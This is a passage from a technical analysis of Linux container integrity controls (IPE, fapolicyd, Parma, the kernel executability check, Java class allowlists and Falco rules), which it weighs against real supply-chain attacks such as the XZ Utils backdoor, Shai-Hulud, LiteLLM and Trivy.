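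The Linux kernel's developer documentation, *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, explains why IPE's designers preferred dm-verity to IMA. They wanted a system that also protected selected data files. IMA would have identified those files by labels in extended attributes, which an attacker with access to the disk while the system was off could have erased. A malicious disk could also have supplied the approved file when IMA first hashed it, then different data when the program later needed a page. With dm-verity, the labels are part of the protected device, and the kernel verifies each block as it is read. One signature can cover the whole device.

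The policy needs protection because anyone who could replace it could allow everything. IPE accepts a new policy only if its signature traces back to a key the kernel trusts, and it won't activate a policy with a lower version number than the current one. The current version number resets to 0.0.0 at each restart, so the system should load its current policy soon after starting. An administrator can withdraw approval from a device with a known flaw by placing a rule that denies its root hash before the rules that allow signed devices.

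The administrator's guide recommends IPE for fixed-function devices such as a network firewall, where the owner supplies all the software. It is a poor fit for general-purpose machines because Linux distributions usually sign packages but not the files inside them. A container that nobody modifies resembles a fixed-function device, but a host that runs dozens of unrelated images may not. IPE has one active policy for the whole machine, and none of the properties in the guide identifies a container, so a rule can't allow a program in one container and exclude it from the others.

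### fapolicyd: a decision outside the kernel

The same comparison can run in an ordinary program. Debian's *fapolicyd* describes a background service that decides whether to allow access to a file, using a trust database and attributes of the file or process. The kernel passes each request to the service and acts on its answer. If a file isn't in the database and a rule denies the action, the user gets a "permission denied" error, according to Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon*.

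Much like a file manifest, the database records a path, a size and a SHA-256 hash for each file, according to Oracle's *About the Trust Database*. On Oracle's system, the package manager DNF acts as a trusted updater and adds entries for the files it installs.

Yet fapolicyd doesn't check the hashes by default, so an organisation can have a complete list of hashes and enforce only a list of paths. In the 2022 version of Debian's *fapolicyd.conf*, the integrity setting defaults to "none". The alternatives are to compare file sizes, use a hash supplied by IMA or compute a new SHA-256 hash. Comparing sizes is fast, but Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* warns that an attacker can replace a file's content without changing its size. Computing hashes is safer but slows the system. Oracle advises against integrity checks altogether because they increase the risk of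 a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another indefinitely.

When containers use overlayfs, it normally prevents fapolicyd from seeing events on the file systems underneath, according to Debian. An administrator can turn on a setting that reveals these events, but according to the same page, fapolicyd has "no source of trust for the container". Its usual database describes the packages on the host. A manifest made from each image could provide a source of trust for the container, if somebody supplied the manifests and kept them separate.

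The Linux mechanisms differ as follows:

| Mechanism | What it identifies | When it checks | Can it refuse to run a program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA measurement | Content of a whole file | On first use, with later review by a verifier | No |
| IMA appraisal | Content of a whole file, by hash or signature | When a process accesses the file | Yes |
| dm-verity | Content of a whole device | As the kernel reads each block | Only by failing to read altered data |
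| fs-verity | Content of one file | As the kernel reads each block | Only by failing to read altered data |
| IPE | A verified device or file | When a process starts a program or maps code | Yes |
| fapolicyd | A path by default, optionally size or hash | When a process asks for access | Yes |

### Parma: proving the contents to someone outside

All of these mechanisms rely on the machine's owner being trustworthy. A bank that rents machines from a cloud provider may want proof that the provider's software, or an intruder who controls it, hasn't substituted another image. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for this case. A group of containers runs in a virtual machine, and an AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory using a technology called SEV-SNP. The host can start the virtual machine and send it commands but can't read or alter its memory.

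The customer writes an execution policy that lists the approved image layers by dm-verity root hash and the order in which they belong. These hashes differ from the layer digests in the image manifest, because they cover the layers as disk images and not as archives. The policy also fixes the commands, environment settings and storage for each container. The system then works as follows:

1. The host starts the virtual machine and gives the processor the policy's digest, which the processor places in a field of its attestation report that can't change afterwards.
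2. A program inside the virtual machine, called the guest agent, hashes the policy it has received and confirms that the result matches the report.
3. When the host asks the agent to mount a layer, the agent compares the layer's root hash with the policy. It refuses if the hash is missing.
4. The agent checks the order of the layers before it merges them, and the command and settings before it starts the container.
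5. A container requests a report signed by the processor. An outside service checks the report against the expected virtual machine and policy, and only then releases the key to the customer's data.

Checking the report once would not be enough if the host could add a malicious container a minute later. Johnson and colleagues argue by induction that the protection lasts. The system starts in a state that the report describes, and the agent permits only the changes that the policy allows. If each allowed change preserves the protection, so does any sequence of them. They assume that the customer has written a sound policy and that the processor works as intended, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from timing or other side effects.

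Parma's policy also covers less than an allowlist of program starts. It governs requests that the host makes to the guest agent, including requests to start a process in a container. The host makes no such request when the web server itself downloads a program into the writable layer and runs it. Parma encrypts that layer and protects it from the host, but doesn't compare its contents with a list. The attestation report can therefore prove which layers the container started from even while an unexpected executable runs inside it. Detecting that program would require another mechanism inside the virtual machine.

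Johnson and colleagues compared ordinary containers with containers in the protected virtual machine, first without an execution policy and then with one. They used one server model, with a 32-core AMD processor.

| Workload | Slowdown from the protected virtual machine | Further slowdown from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC2017 integer tests, on average | 13.1% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Redis, a database held in memory | 18% | 1% |
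| Triton, a server for machine-learning models | 26% | 1% |

The hardware protection causes nearly all of the slowdown. Individual SPEC2017 tests varied widely around the averages, slowing by 1% to 38%. The largest slowdown came with heavy use of the encrypted writable storage, so a service that writes a lot to disk could slow by more than the 26% that the paper gives as its upper figure. By the time of the paper, Microsoft had deployed Parma as the basis for confidential containers on its Azure Container Instances service.

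Attestation can also leave out part of the software. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* that reports from protected virtual machines mostly cover the initial contents of memory and miss important parts such as the root file system. Their system, CITADEL++, lets data owners such as hospitals train a model on their data without showing it to the model's owner. It builds on an existing project, Confidential Containers, and strengthens the integrity checks on virtual machine and container images. Isolation and integrity checks together added 3.6% overhead to training a transformer, a common type of AI model, so the integrity checks alone may have added less.

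### Are hashes stronger evidence than origin?

A file's hash is stronger evidence of its content than the layer it came from. A hash check can correct the layer-origin test in two cases, when an unchanged program sits in the writable layer and when somebody has altered an image layer from the host. It detects nothing more when a process inside the container overwrites a program, because the layer-origin test already reports that.

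The drawback is that the list has to match the software. A manifest tied to an image digest stays correct for that image, because neither the image nor its digest can change. It becomes wrong for a container when somebody updates a program inside the container, or when the sensor still has the previous build's manifest. Both the hash test and the layer-origin test report an update inside the container. With an outdated manifest, the hash test raises false alarms because the manifest lacks the hashes of programs that changed in the new build. The layer-origin test doesn't, because those programs are all in read-only layers.

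Oracle's *Managing File Trusts* describes the equivalent on an ordinary server. If an administrator updates a package with the rpm command instead of DNF, the files no longer match the sizes and hashes in the trust database. The files may still be good, since the mismatch shows only that they changed without an update to the list.

An operator can avoid such alarms by delivering each manifest with its image and retiring the manifest when the last container from that image is gone. Keeping the hashes of every past release on one list would also avoid them, but it would weaken the test considerably, because a program with a known flaw would stay approved after its replacement.

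Verified layers are a useful compromise for containers that nobody is supposed to change. The operator records one root hash per layer, dm-verity detects tampering with the layer, and a layer-origin test reports programs that come from outside the verified layers. This still produces an alert when a start-up script changes the web server's permissions, but the operator doesn't have to list every program. File hashes are worth the extra upkeep mainly where containers often copy or adjust approved programs, or where an investigator needs to know exactly which version ran.

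## Which untrusted code can run without an unexpected executable?

The layer-origin test and the hash test check only the program that the kernel starts. A program from the approved image can therefore run untrusted code that arrives as a script, a Java class or a shared library. Other controls catch some of this code, but they usually add alerts, need upkeep or reduce convenience.

### Scripts run by an approved interpreter

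Sysdig puts this case first in its list of known limitations. If an attacker downloads a Python script and runs it with the Python that came with the image, its drift policy doesn't detect the script. (The list also covers mounted volumes and the number of containers: on kernels older than 5.13, the sensor can monitor at most 128 containers per machine.)

Both tests accept the process because its executable is the approved Python interpreter. Neither test checks the command line, which is the only difference from a normal start.

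Some code doesn't appear on the command line as a file. Python can import a module while it runs, take a line of code as an argument or read typed commands. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure bits*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, describes the limits of the kernel's IMA checks on executable files. The checks cover a script that a user starts directly by its path, but not a script passed to Python as an argument, an imported module or typed commands.

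This is a serious gap because a script can do most of what a compiled tool can. A Python script can make any system call and open any file that its process has permission to use.

One response is to inspect the script itself. Google Cloud collects the Bash and Python code that runs in a container and uses a machine-learning model to classify it as malicious or not. Google rates a malicious-script finding as critical severity and an added-binary finding as low. It says the model can identify previously unseen malicious scripts because it doesn't rely on signatures of known malware.

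The model infers a script's purpose, so it can make mistakes that a comparison of hashes can't. A script that deletes old files may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on whose files they are. Google's overview gives no error rates for the model. It also covers only Bash and Python, so an organisation whose images contain Perl or Node.js, which runs JavaScript, needs another way to check scripts in those languages. The detector service also has to receive the script's text, which may be a problem if scripts contain passwords.

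The other response is to leave the interpreter out of the image, so that an intruder would have to bring one. But many services are written in Python and can't run without an interpreter. Even where a service doesn't need a shell, engineers often use one to investigate faults and would need another way to do so.

### The kernel's executability check

Linux 6.14 added a way for an interpreter to check whether the kernel would allow a script to run as a program. The interpreter makes the check with a flag named AT_EXECVE_CHECK, and two settings called securebits specify how it should act on the result. Linus Torvalds merged the feature on 23 January 2025, according to *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*.

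The flag works with execveat, a close relative of execve. Suppose Python is about to run a script in /tmp:

1. Python opens the script and calls execveat with the flag and a reference to the open file.
2. The kernel applies the checks it would apply if a process had tried to start the file as a program, but starts nothing.
3. The kernel returns 0 if it would have allowed execution, and an error otherwise.
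4. Python reads the securebits and either runs the script or refuses.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* recommends that interpreters always make the call, even when the securebits don't require them to act on the result. Administrators can then log what would have failed before they enforce anything. Of the two securebits, SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE covers files and SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE covers typed commands and code passed as an argument.

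| Restrict files | Deny interactive | What a cooperating interpreter does | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs everything | The default, and preparation for enforcement |
| On | Off | Refuses files that fail the check, accepts typed commands | Sessions of trusted users |
| Off | On | Runs script files, refuses typed commands | Services whose scripts another mechanism already verifies |
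| On | On | Refuses both | System services that should run only trusted scripts |

Container software can set a container's securebits and lock them so that processes inside can't clear them. The last row is the natural choice for a web server that runs only the organisation's own scripts.

The check's effectiveness depends on the policy behind it. Execute permission alone is a weak criterion, because a process can usually set it on files it has created. The documentation therefore calls for a system in which only trusted code is executable and nobody can both write a file and execute it. IPE, the kernel module that can refuse programs without approved hashes or signatures, can provide such a policy. Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/2] ipe*, explains that IPE could previously enforce its rules on the interpreter but not on the scripts it ran. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'ipe-pr-20251202'*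 (2025) added support for the flag in December 2025. A cooperating Python interpreter on a machine with a suitable IPE policy would now refuse the downloaded script in /tmp.

A script could also change after the check and before the interpreter reads it. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, says that the executability check, which he wrote, works well where malicious processes can't modify scripts, but that general-purpose distributions may not offer that protection. He proposed that the kernel let an interpreter block writing to a script while reading it. Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, rejected the idea, arguing that it would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable and probably break existing software, and that interpreters should handle the problem themselves. Salaün agreed that his approach wasn't a good one but doubted that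 interpreters could get the same guarantee by themselves. A container with verified, read-only layers largely avoids this problem, because its approved scripts can't change.

### Do interpreters make the check?

An interpreter that doesn't make the call still runs the script, however the securebits are set. The evidence available in 2026 does not show that any widely used interpreter makes the call in its standard release.

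Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of Linux developers, listed Python, Perl, Bash and the C library as software that would have to change, and said a toy interpreter would show how. In August 2025, five months after Linux 6.14 came out, the programme of Linux Security Summit Europe still described adapting the interpreters as a next step. The developer who raised the matter on Python's forum had found only an open request for Perl, but said he might have missed other work. A reply said that adding the checking functions to standard Python was probably not "on the table currently", partly because users would take it as a promise of complete security that the project doesn't have the staff to keep.

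In mid-2026, musl, a small C library common in container images, still had no ready-made function for the execveat system call. Soss (2026), in *[PATCH v2] add execveat syscall wrapper* proposed adding one on 30 June. The more widespread glibc has had one since 2021. Programs can make the system call without such a function, but it is less convenient.

An organisation that builds its own images doesn't have to wait for the interpreter projects. The reply on Python's forum suggests building a version of Python that registers its own checks as audit hooks, which Python calls at sensitive points such as imports. The Linux kernel documentation also allows interpreters built for self-contained images to always enforce the check and ignore the securebits. The organisation then has to maintain its custom build through every Python security update.

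Every file the interpreter treats as code should pass the check, including imported modules. But Python modules don't usually have execute permission, because they have never needed it. If the restriction on files took effect before those permissions were changed, Python would refuse to load much of its own standard library.

Even if the interpreter in the image performs the executability check, an intruder could bring another one that doesn't. The older tests would report that interpreter as an unexpected executable, so the executability check works best alongside a check on program starts.

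### Java classes

Java has a similar problem. A Java application consists of classes, units of compiled code that a program called the Java virtual machine loads as it needs them. After the kernel starts the virtual machine, it can load classes from disk, download them or generate them in memory without starting another program.

The best-known abuse of this exploited Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a Java logging library. An attacker sent a server specially written text. When the server logged the text, Log4j interpreted part of it as an instruction to look up an object on another machine, and the Java virtual machine fetched and ran the attacker's class. The first malicious code in such an attack runs inside an approved process, so the layer-origin and hash tests can't detect the attack unless that code starts another program.

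Sharma, Wittlinger and colleagues (2024), in *SBOM.EXE*, move the allowlist into the virtual machine. The name refers to a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in an application. Before deployment, their tool builds a list of permitted classes, each with a checksum, from three sources:

- It scans Java's standard library.
- It downloads the application's dependencies from a public registry and adds their classes, along with the application's own.
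- It runs the application's tests and records every class that the virtual machine generates or downloads during them.

In production, a component attached to the virtual machine computes the checksum of each class as it loads. If the class is missing from the list or its checksum differs, the component stops the whole application before the class runs.

Generated classes are harder to hash than files. The virtual machine may name the same class $Proxy14 in one run and $Proxy21 in the next, and may arrange its contents in a different order. The tool replaces the name with a fixed one and sorts the bytes before it computes the checksum. The checksum is then stable between runs, but it is a looser match than an ordinary hash because it ignores the order of the bytes.

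For the test application with the Log4Shell flaw, the list had more than 25,000 classes, nearly all of them from the standard library. Only 27 appeared while the application ran. Sharma and colleagues reproduced Log4Shell and two other critical flaws, one in the H2 database and one in a library for reading configuration files. In all three tests, the tool stopped the application before the malicious class ran. These were small demonstration programs with one attack each, and every attack depended on loading a class that wasn't on the list. The results provide little evidence about attacks that misuse classes already on it. A malicious dependency would pass, because the tool adds every dependency's classes to the list.

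The list depends on good test coverage. In trials on three real applications, it failed to match some legitimate classes, and any of these mismatches would have stopped a healthy application in production. PDFBox, a tool for PDF files, loaded four classes that its own tests had never triggered. Ttorrent, a file-downloading program, produced 11 mismatches: one class that no test had covered, and ten that differed because the registry held an older compilation than the one in use. Adding tests fixed the missing classes in both programs, and hosting the dependencies privately fixed the old compilations. GraphHopper, a route planner, was only partly compatible because one of its dependencies gives generated classes random names, which can't match a list made in advance.

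The extra running time depends heavily on whether the measurement includes warm-up, the period in which the virtual machine loads and optimises its code.

| Application | Overhead including warm-up | Overhead after warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | 24.1% ± 29.2 | 1.0% ± 2.9 |
| Ttorrent | 6.5% ± 46.8 | 0.2% ± 6.7 |
| GraphHopper | 48.7% ± 40.6 | 0.0% ± 19.6 |

Sharma and colleagues summarise the overhead as at most 1%, which is fair for a server that runs for weeks. The figures that include warm-up matter more for containers that start and stop often, because each new container checks its classes again. Only the GraphHopper figure with warm-up is larger than its error margin.

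### Shared libraries

An approved process can load a shared library at startup or later, for example as a plug-in, and the library then runs with all of that process's permissions. If the web server loads a malicious library from the writable layer, a check on program starts misses the library because the only program that started is the web server.

The gap for libraries is easier to close than the one for scripts, because IMA and IPE can check a library when a process maps it into memory as executable code. Google Cloud rates an added library as low severity, as it does an added binary, but issues a separate critical finding if it uses threat intelligence to identify the library as malicious.

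Checking libraries as well as executables gives the sensor more events to examine, since one program may load dozens of libraries. An unexpected library can also be harmless. Some Java and Python packages carry a compiled library inside an archive and unpack it into a temporary directory when they start. The library file is then new to the container although its contents came with the image, so the operator has to add an exception or unpack the library when building the image.

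Google also has a detector for changes to a system file that makes every program load an extra library. This detector and Google's other file-monitoring detectors are off by default because they can slow down containers that read and write heavily.

### Code held only in memory

Linux lets a process create a file that exists only in memory and run it as a program. The layer-origin test misses this program because the file is outside the overlay. The sensor still receives an event when the program starts, so a hash test can report it if the sensor hashes in-memory files.

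Falco has a separate rule for this, "Fileless execution via memfd_create", named after the system call that creates files in memory. The rule triggers when a process has just started a program whose file exists only in memory, unless the process is on the operator's list of exceptions. It comes with the standard release, applies to hosts as well as containers, and has critical priority. Detecting this is much simpler than judging a script, because few programs have a good reason to start this way. The exception list covers those few, but each entry leaves a small gap in detection.

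A program can also stay off the disk in /dev/shm, a directory that Linux holds in memory so that processes can share data. Falco's rule for this directory matches paths and also covers some shell scripts run from it. Falco's maintainers warn that a container may share /dev/shm with the host or other containers, and that files there survive when the container restarts. Google Cloud has detectors for both memory-only files and /dev/shm, and rates their findings as high severity.

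Code can also enter the memory of a process that is already running, for instance when an intruder exploits a flaw in the web server. No program starts and there may be no file, so neither the layer-origin test nor the hash test applies. Falco has a rule that detects one way of doing this, where a process uses the kernel's debugging interface to alter another process, but debuggers also trigger the rule.

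Much ordinary software depends on creating new code in memory, so a general ban would be impractical. Java's virtual machine and many JavaScript engines speed programs up by compiling parts of them into machine code as they run. According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE cannot verify such code because there is no approved original to compare it with.

### Programs on mounted volumes

Mounted volumes are also outside the overlay, so Sysdig doesn't normally count a program on a persistent volume as drifted. It says that a malicious program downloaded to one would go undetected. These volumes remain after a container is deleted, so if an operator replaces a compromised container, the new one may use the same volume, with the intruder's tool still on it.

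Sysdig offers an option that treats every program on a mounted volume as drifted. This works well if the volumes hold only data. If a container legitimately runs software from a volume, such as tools that several containers share, the option produces an alert each time. With prevention on, it blocks the software, so Sysdig advises caution. An operator can exempt files by path, but the exemption also covers any file that later takes the same path.

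An older Linux alternative for data volumes is to mount them with the `noexec` option, which makes the kernel refuse to start any program from them. An interpreter that makes the executability check would refuse scripts there too, because the check would fail. A hash test doesn't need a special rule for volumes, but the manifest covers only the image, so legitimate software on a volume needs its own list.

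### Approved tools with a harmful purpose

An intruder may not need to bring any code. Many images contain a shell, a program for downloading files and perhaps a compiler, all of which pass both tests. If the intruder uses the shell to read a password file and the download program to send it elsewhere, no unexpected executable has run.

Rules about behaviour can help here. Google Cloud issues a critical finding when a process that doesn't normally start shells starts one, as the web server in the example might after an attack. This rule checks which approved program started another, which the layer-origin and hash tests don't check. Google also has low-severity detectors for compilers, tools that copy files between machines, and netcat, a general-purpose network tool. The detectors for compilers and copying tools are off by default.

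Falco has similar rules for network tools and download programs, but doesn't load either by default. Its maintainers recommend engineering work on the network-tool rule so that it doesn't flag a high volume of legitimate events, and careful profiling before relying on the download rule. They describe another rule, which detects searches for private keys, as mostly useful against unsophisticated attackers, because a shell's built-in commands can read files without starting another program.

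Blocking or removing the tools gives a clearer result. Sysdig lets an operator prohibit named programs even if they came with the image, which can help when a supplier's image contains tools that the application doesn't use. Its exceptions override its prohibitions, so a broad exception can allow a prohibited program to run without anyone noticing. Removing the tools when building the image is more thorough, but the organisation has to find out what the application uses, including in rare situations such as error recovery, and its engineers lose the same tools.

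Removing programs from a container can't help if the misused program is the application itself. A flaw in a web server may let an intruder read its files through ordinary web requests, without starting a shell or any other new process. Network monitoring may then be the best remaining source of evidence. Falco's maintainers say that network rules can often provide the only definitive evidence, but they have deprecated and disabled their general rule for unexpected outbound connections. That rule needs a profile of each environment's normal traffic.

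### Detection by type of code

The table assumes a layer-origin test without special rules for volumes or memory, and a hash test that covers program starts only.

| Untrusted code | Layer-origin test | Hash test | What could detect or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script run by the image's interpreter | Misses it | Misses it | Analysis of script content, an interpreter that makes the executability check, or removal of the interpreter |
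| Class loaded by the Java virtual machine | Misses it | Misses it | An allowlist of classes inside the virtual machine |
| Shared library loaded by an approved process | Misses it | Misses it | Detection of added libraries, IMA or IPE |
| Program started from a memory-only file | Misses it | Reports it if the sensor hashes such files | Falco's rule for memory-only files |
| Code placed in a running process | Misses it | Misses it | Rules for particular methods, with partial coverage |
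| Program on a mounted volume | Misses it | Reports it | Treating programs on volumes as drifted, or mounting volumes without permission to execute |
| Approved tool used for harm | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rules about behaviour, or removal of the tool |

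## Which supply-chain attacks does the check reveal?

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder puts malicious code into software that the victim gets from someone else, such as a library, a package or a finished image. The layer-origin and hash tests' ability to reveal the attack depends mainly on when the code arrives. If the code was in the image when the organisation approved it, it passes both tests. Only a program that arrives after the container starts can be an unexpected executable, but some attacks that arrive then use only scripts.

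| When the malicious code arrives | Incident | Layer-origin and hash tests |
|---|---|---|
| In a component, before anyone builds the image | XZ Utils backdoor, 2024 | Both accept it |
| During the build of an official release | Trivy, March 2026 | Both accept it if the release is in the approved image |
| After the container starts, with compiled programs | Second Shai-Hulud campaign, November 2025 | Both report the programs when they start |
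| After the container starts, as Python code only | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Both accept it |

The last column is an inference from how the tests work. None of the incident reports describes an alert from either test. The attacks were found by chance or through alerts from other kinds of rule.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor inside the approved image

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux, and many other programs use its library, liblzma. Freund (2024) disclosed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March 2024 that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor (CVE-2024-3094). He had noticed that remote logins on Debian's development version were using too much processor time. A refused login took 0.807 seconds with the malicious library and 0.299 seconds without it.

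Most of the malicious code was in the project's public source repository, disguised as compressed test files. The release archives, from which Linux distributions build their packages, also contained a line that was not in the repository. During a build, this line ran a hidden script, which added a malicious component to liblzma if the build was for a Debian or RPM package on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux with the usual compiler.

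The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that accepts remote logins. Although sshd doesn't use liblzma directly, Debian and several other distributions patch it to work with the service manager systemd, whose library depends on liblzma. The patched sshd therefore loaded the backdoor when it started, and the backdoor replaced a function for checking login keys. Freund had not yet worked out exactly what this allowed, but thought it probably gave an attacker some form of access before login.

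If an organisation had built an image with sshd from the affected Debian packages, both sshd and liblzma would have been in read-only layers and on the file manifest. The layer-origin and hash tests would have accepted both files, even if the tests covered libraries. An attacker with the right key could have used the backdoor as soon as the container started, without causing an alert.

A repair could cause one, however, because a check on libraries would report a clean version that an engineer installed in the running container.

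Falco now has a rule that triggers when sshd opens a file with either affected version number in its name. The maintainers could write this denylist rule only because somebody had already found the backdoor. Falco doesn't load it by default.

The malicious images remained available after they were reported. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) identified 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, a public registry, that still contained the backdoor in August 2025. Other people had built images on top of these, bringing the total to more than 35. In four of these derived images, the affected tag was the latest one available. The true total may be much higher, because Binarly checked only Debian-based images in a hand-made list of repositories and did not look for images built on the derived ones. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index that shows which images use a given base.

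Debian left its images online as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly agrees that people should use current images, but considers leaving the old ones available a significant risk. It also points out that an attacker needs the backdoor's key and access to a container running an SSH service, which many application containers don't run.

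### Shai-Hulud: programs fetched during installation

The Shai-Hulud campaigns spread through npm, the main package registry and package manager for JavaScript. An npm package can include a preinstall script, a command that npm runs before it installs the package. According to Check Point's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025), attackers compromised hundreds of packages and more than 25,000 GitHub repositories within a few hours in November 2025, and their preinstall script ran even when the installation failed.

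Sysdig (2025) and Microsoft analysed the code. The table shows how the tests apply to the main steps they describe, assuming that somebody installs an infected package in a running container whose image has Node.js, a shell and the usual Linux tools, but not Bun.

| What happens | Program that starts | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| npm runs the preinstall script | Node.js | Accept it |
| The script downloads Bun, another program for running JavaScript | Shell and curl | Accept them |
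| Bun runs a disguised script of about 10 MB | Bun | Report it |
| The script installs a GitHub Actions runner, through which the attacker can later send commands | The runner | Report it |
| The script searches the disk for passwords and keys | TruffleHog, a secret scanner | Report it |
| If the script finds no npm access token, it overwrites the user's files | shred | Accept it |

This is one of the strongest cases for allowlisting among real attacks. Bun, TruffleHog and the runner are all legitimate programs, so a list of known malware would not normally include them. Both tests would report them because they were not in the image.

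The first report would also come before the main script had stolen anything, because the preinstall script does little except fetch and start Bun. A monitor that blocked unexpected executables would stop this version of the attack at that point. If the monitor only raised alerts, the script would keep running while somebody read them, and could collect cloud credentials, publish them in a public repository and, if it found a valid npm token, add itself to as many as 100 of the owner's packages. The organisation could still use the alert to identify which container's credentials to revoke.

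If the image already had Bun, the first report would come later, when the runner or TruffleHog started. The main script can collect secrets from cloud services without either of them, so some of the theft could go unreported.

However, organisations often install npm packages while building an image rather than in a running container. Microsoft therefore considers the risk higher during builds than in running cloud workloads. A sensor on the production machines can't detect a program that runs on the build machine, and a hosted build service may not let customers install a sensor. On a developer's laptop, there may be no container.

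An infected build can also affect the next approval. If the runner stays in the home directory after a build step, it can become part of an image layer, and both tests would then accept it.

Microsoft reports one alert from containers, for suspicious use of shred on hidden files. This behavioural rule triggered when the malware was already destroying data. Microsoft later added an alert specific to the campaign. Sysdig recommends two of its own rules, one for network tools that start during an npm installation and one for contact with the metadata service, an internal address where cloud machines can get temporary credentials.

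Falco has a similar rule for npm installations, which raises an alert when a network tool starts in a container and one of its ancestor processes is installing an npm package, unless the operator has exempted the activity. The tool may well have come with the image, so the rule can detect a suspicious combination of approved programs. It can also raise the alert during the download, before the downloaded program runs.

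The rule belongs to Falco's "sandbox" set, which isn't loaded by default. An operator should also check which tools it covers. Falco's examples of network tools are netcat, nmap, tcpdump and socat. A separate rule for download programs covers curl, which Shai-Hulud used to fetch Bun, and wget. Adding curl to the network tool rule would probably cause more false alarms, since some legitimate packages also download files when they install.

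Later campaigns kept the same method. In April 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four packages used with SAP's business software, and Snyk's *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (2026) found that these also downloaded Bun before installation. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes an August campaign that affected more than 400 packages, in which the malware deleted its temporary copy of Bun after use. A sensor that checks programs as they start would still report Bun, but a tool that only scanned the writable layer periodically could miss it. The sensor's alert would need enough detail to identify the program, because an investigator would have no file to examine.

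Elastic learned of the August campaign from a tool that monitors newly published packages in the registry, not from detection in a container. Elastic recommends npm 12 or later, which blocks preinstall scripts by default. All three attacks started with such a script, so the block would remove that step, though packages that need preinstall scripts may require an exception.

### LiteLLM: malicious Python code and an approved interpreter

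LiteLLM is a Python library that sends requests to many providers of large language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to a timeline by Integrity360 (2026), version 1.82.7 was published at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

The malicious code started differently in the two versions. In 1.82.7, it was in an ordinary source file of the library (OSV, 2026). In 1.82.8, the attackers also added a small .pth file. Python processes such files whenever it starts, so installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the code, while 1.82.7 had to be imported by a program (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, reports that the added file was 34,628 bytes and ran a script that stole credentials.

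Suppose a container installs version 1.82.8 an hour after it starts. The code arrives after approval, as in the Shai-Hulud example, but it needs no new executable. It runs in the image's own Python, which both tests accept, and could steal credentials as soon as Python next starts. If the script later fetched a compiled program, either test would report that program, but probably too late to prevent the theft.

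The release also spread to Kubernetes clusters, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported it to PyPI. If such malware starts new containers from an ordinary public image, the tests find no difference between each container and that image. Falco has an optional rule for containers not on an allowed list, but its maintainers warn that keeping the list current takes consistent effort.

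Network monitoring is hard to apply here because LiteLLM's purpose is to make outbound connections. Falco can report any outbound connection by a Python program, but a useful rule would need a list of the model providers that the organisation uses. Integrity360 says the attackers had registered a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. A person reading a log might easily mistake it for the real one, but a rule that allowed only the exact domains on the list would report it.

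FutureSearch found the malware by accident. According to Integrity360, the malware crashed a machine by starting ever more processes, and FutureSearch identified the cause at 11:48, 56 minutes after the release of 1.82.8. A script that runs at every Python start and itself starts Python would have this effect, though Integrity360 doesn't give that much detail. A sensor would have recorded a very large number of program starts, all approved. A rule about the number of starts could have caught the malware, but the two tests check each start separately.

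METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) relays LiteLLM's statement that customers who ran its official Docker image were not affected. That image uses fixed versions of its dependencies and didn't use the malicious packages. An organisation that built its own image with the newest LiteLLM during those few hours could have put the stealer into an approved layer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) later gave SHA-256 checksums for the audited PyPI and Docker releases, so users could compare their own copies.

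### Trivy: when the official release is malicious

LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner in their build pipeline that checks images and other software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier, and Trivy's maintainers confirmed the malicious release, according to InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

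The vulnerability record reproduced by Mondoo (2026) traces the attack on Trivy to an incomplete recovery from an earlier one. After an incident disclosed on 1 March, the project replaced its credentials over several days without revoking all the old ones at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials. On 19 March, the attacker published Trivy 0.69.4. According to the reconstruction in *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026), the project's own build system fetched the attacker's source files from a lookalike domain and compiled them into the program, so users received a credential stealer in an official release.

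The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, an add-on for running the scanner in a build pipeline. (Proulx (2026) counted 75 of 76 in an early report, *20 Days Later*.) A tag is a label that whoever controls the project can point at different contents, so a pipeline that requested a version it had used safely for months could have received malware.

A timeline by Robert (2026) shows that 0.69.4 appeared at about 17:43 UTC and that the project had removed the malicious files by about 20:38. But the attacker regained access. Aqua Security (2026), which maintains Trivy, reports that malicious images tagged 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 appeared on Docker Hub at about 16:00 UTC on 22 March. In a separate article, Robert (2026) adds that the "latest" tag pointed to 0.69.6 at the time. The UAE Cyber Security Council's advisory, *Critical Supply Chain Compromise in Trivy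 Ecosystem* (2026), also lists container images among the malicious files.

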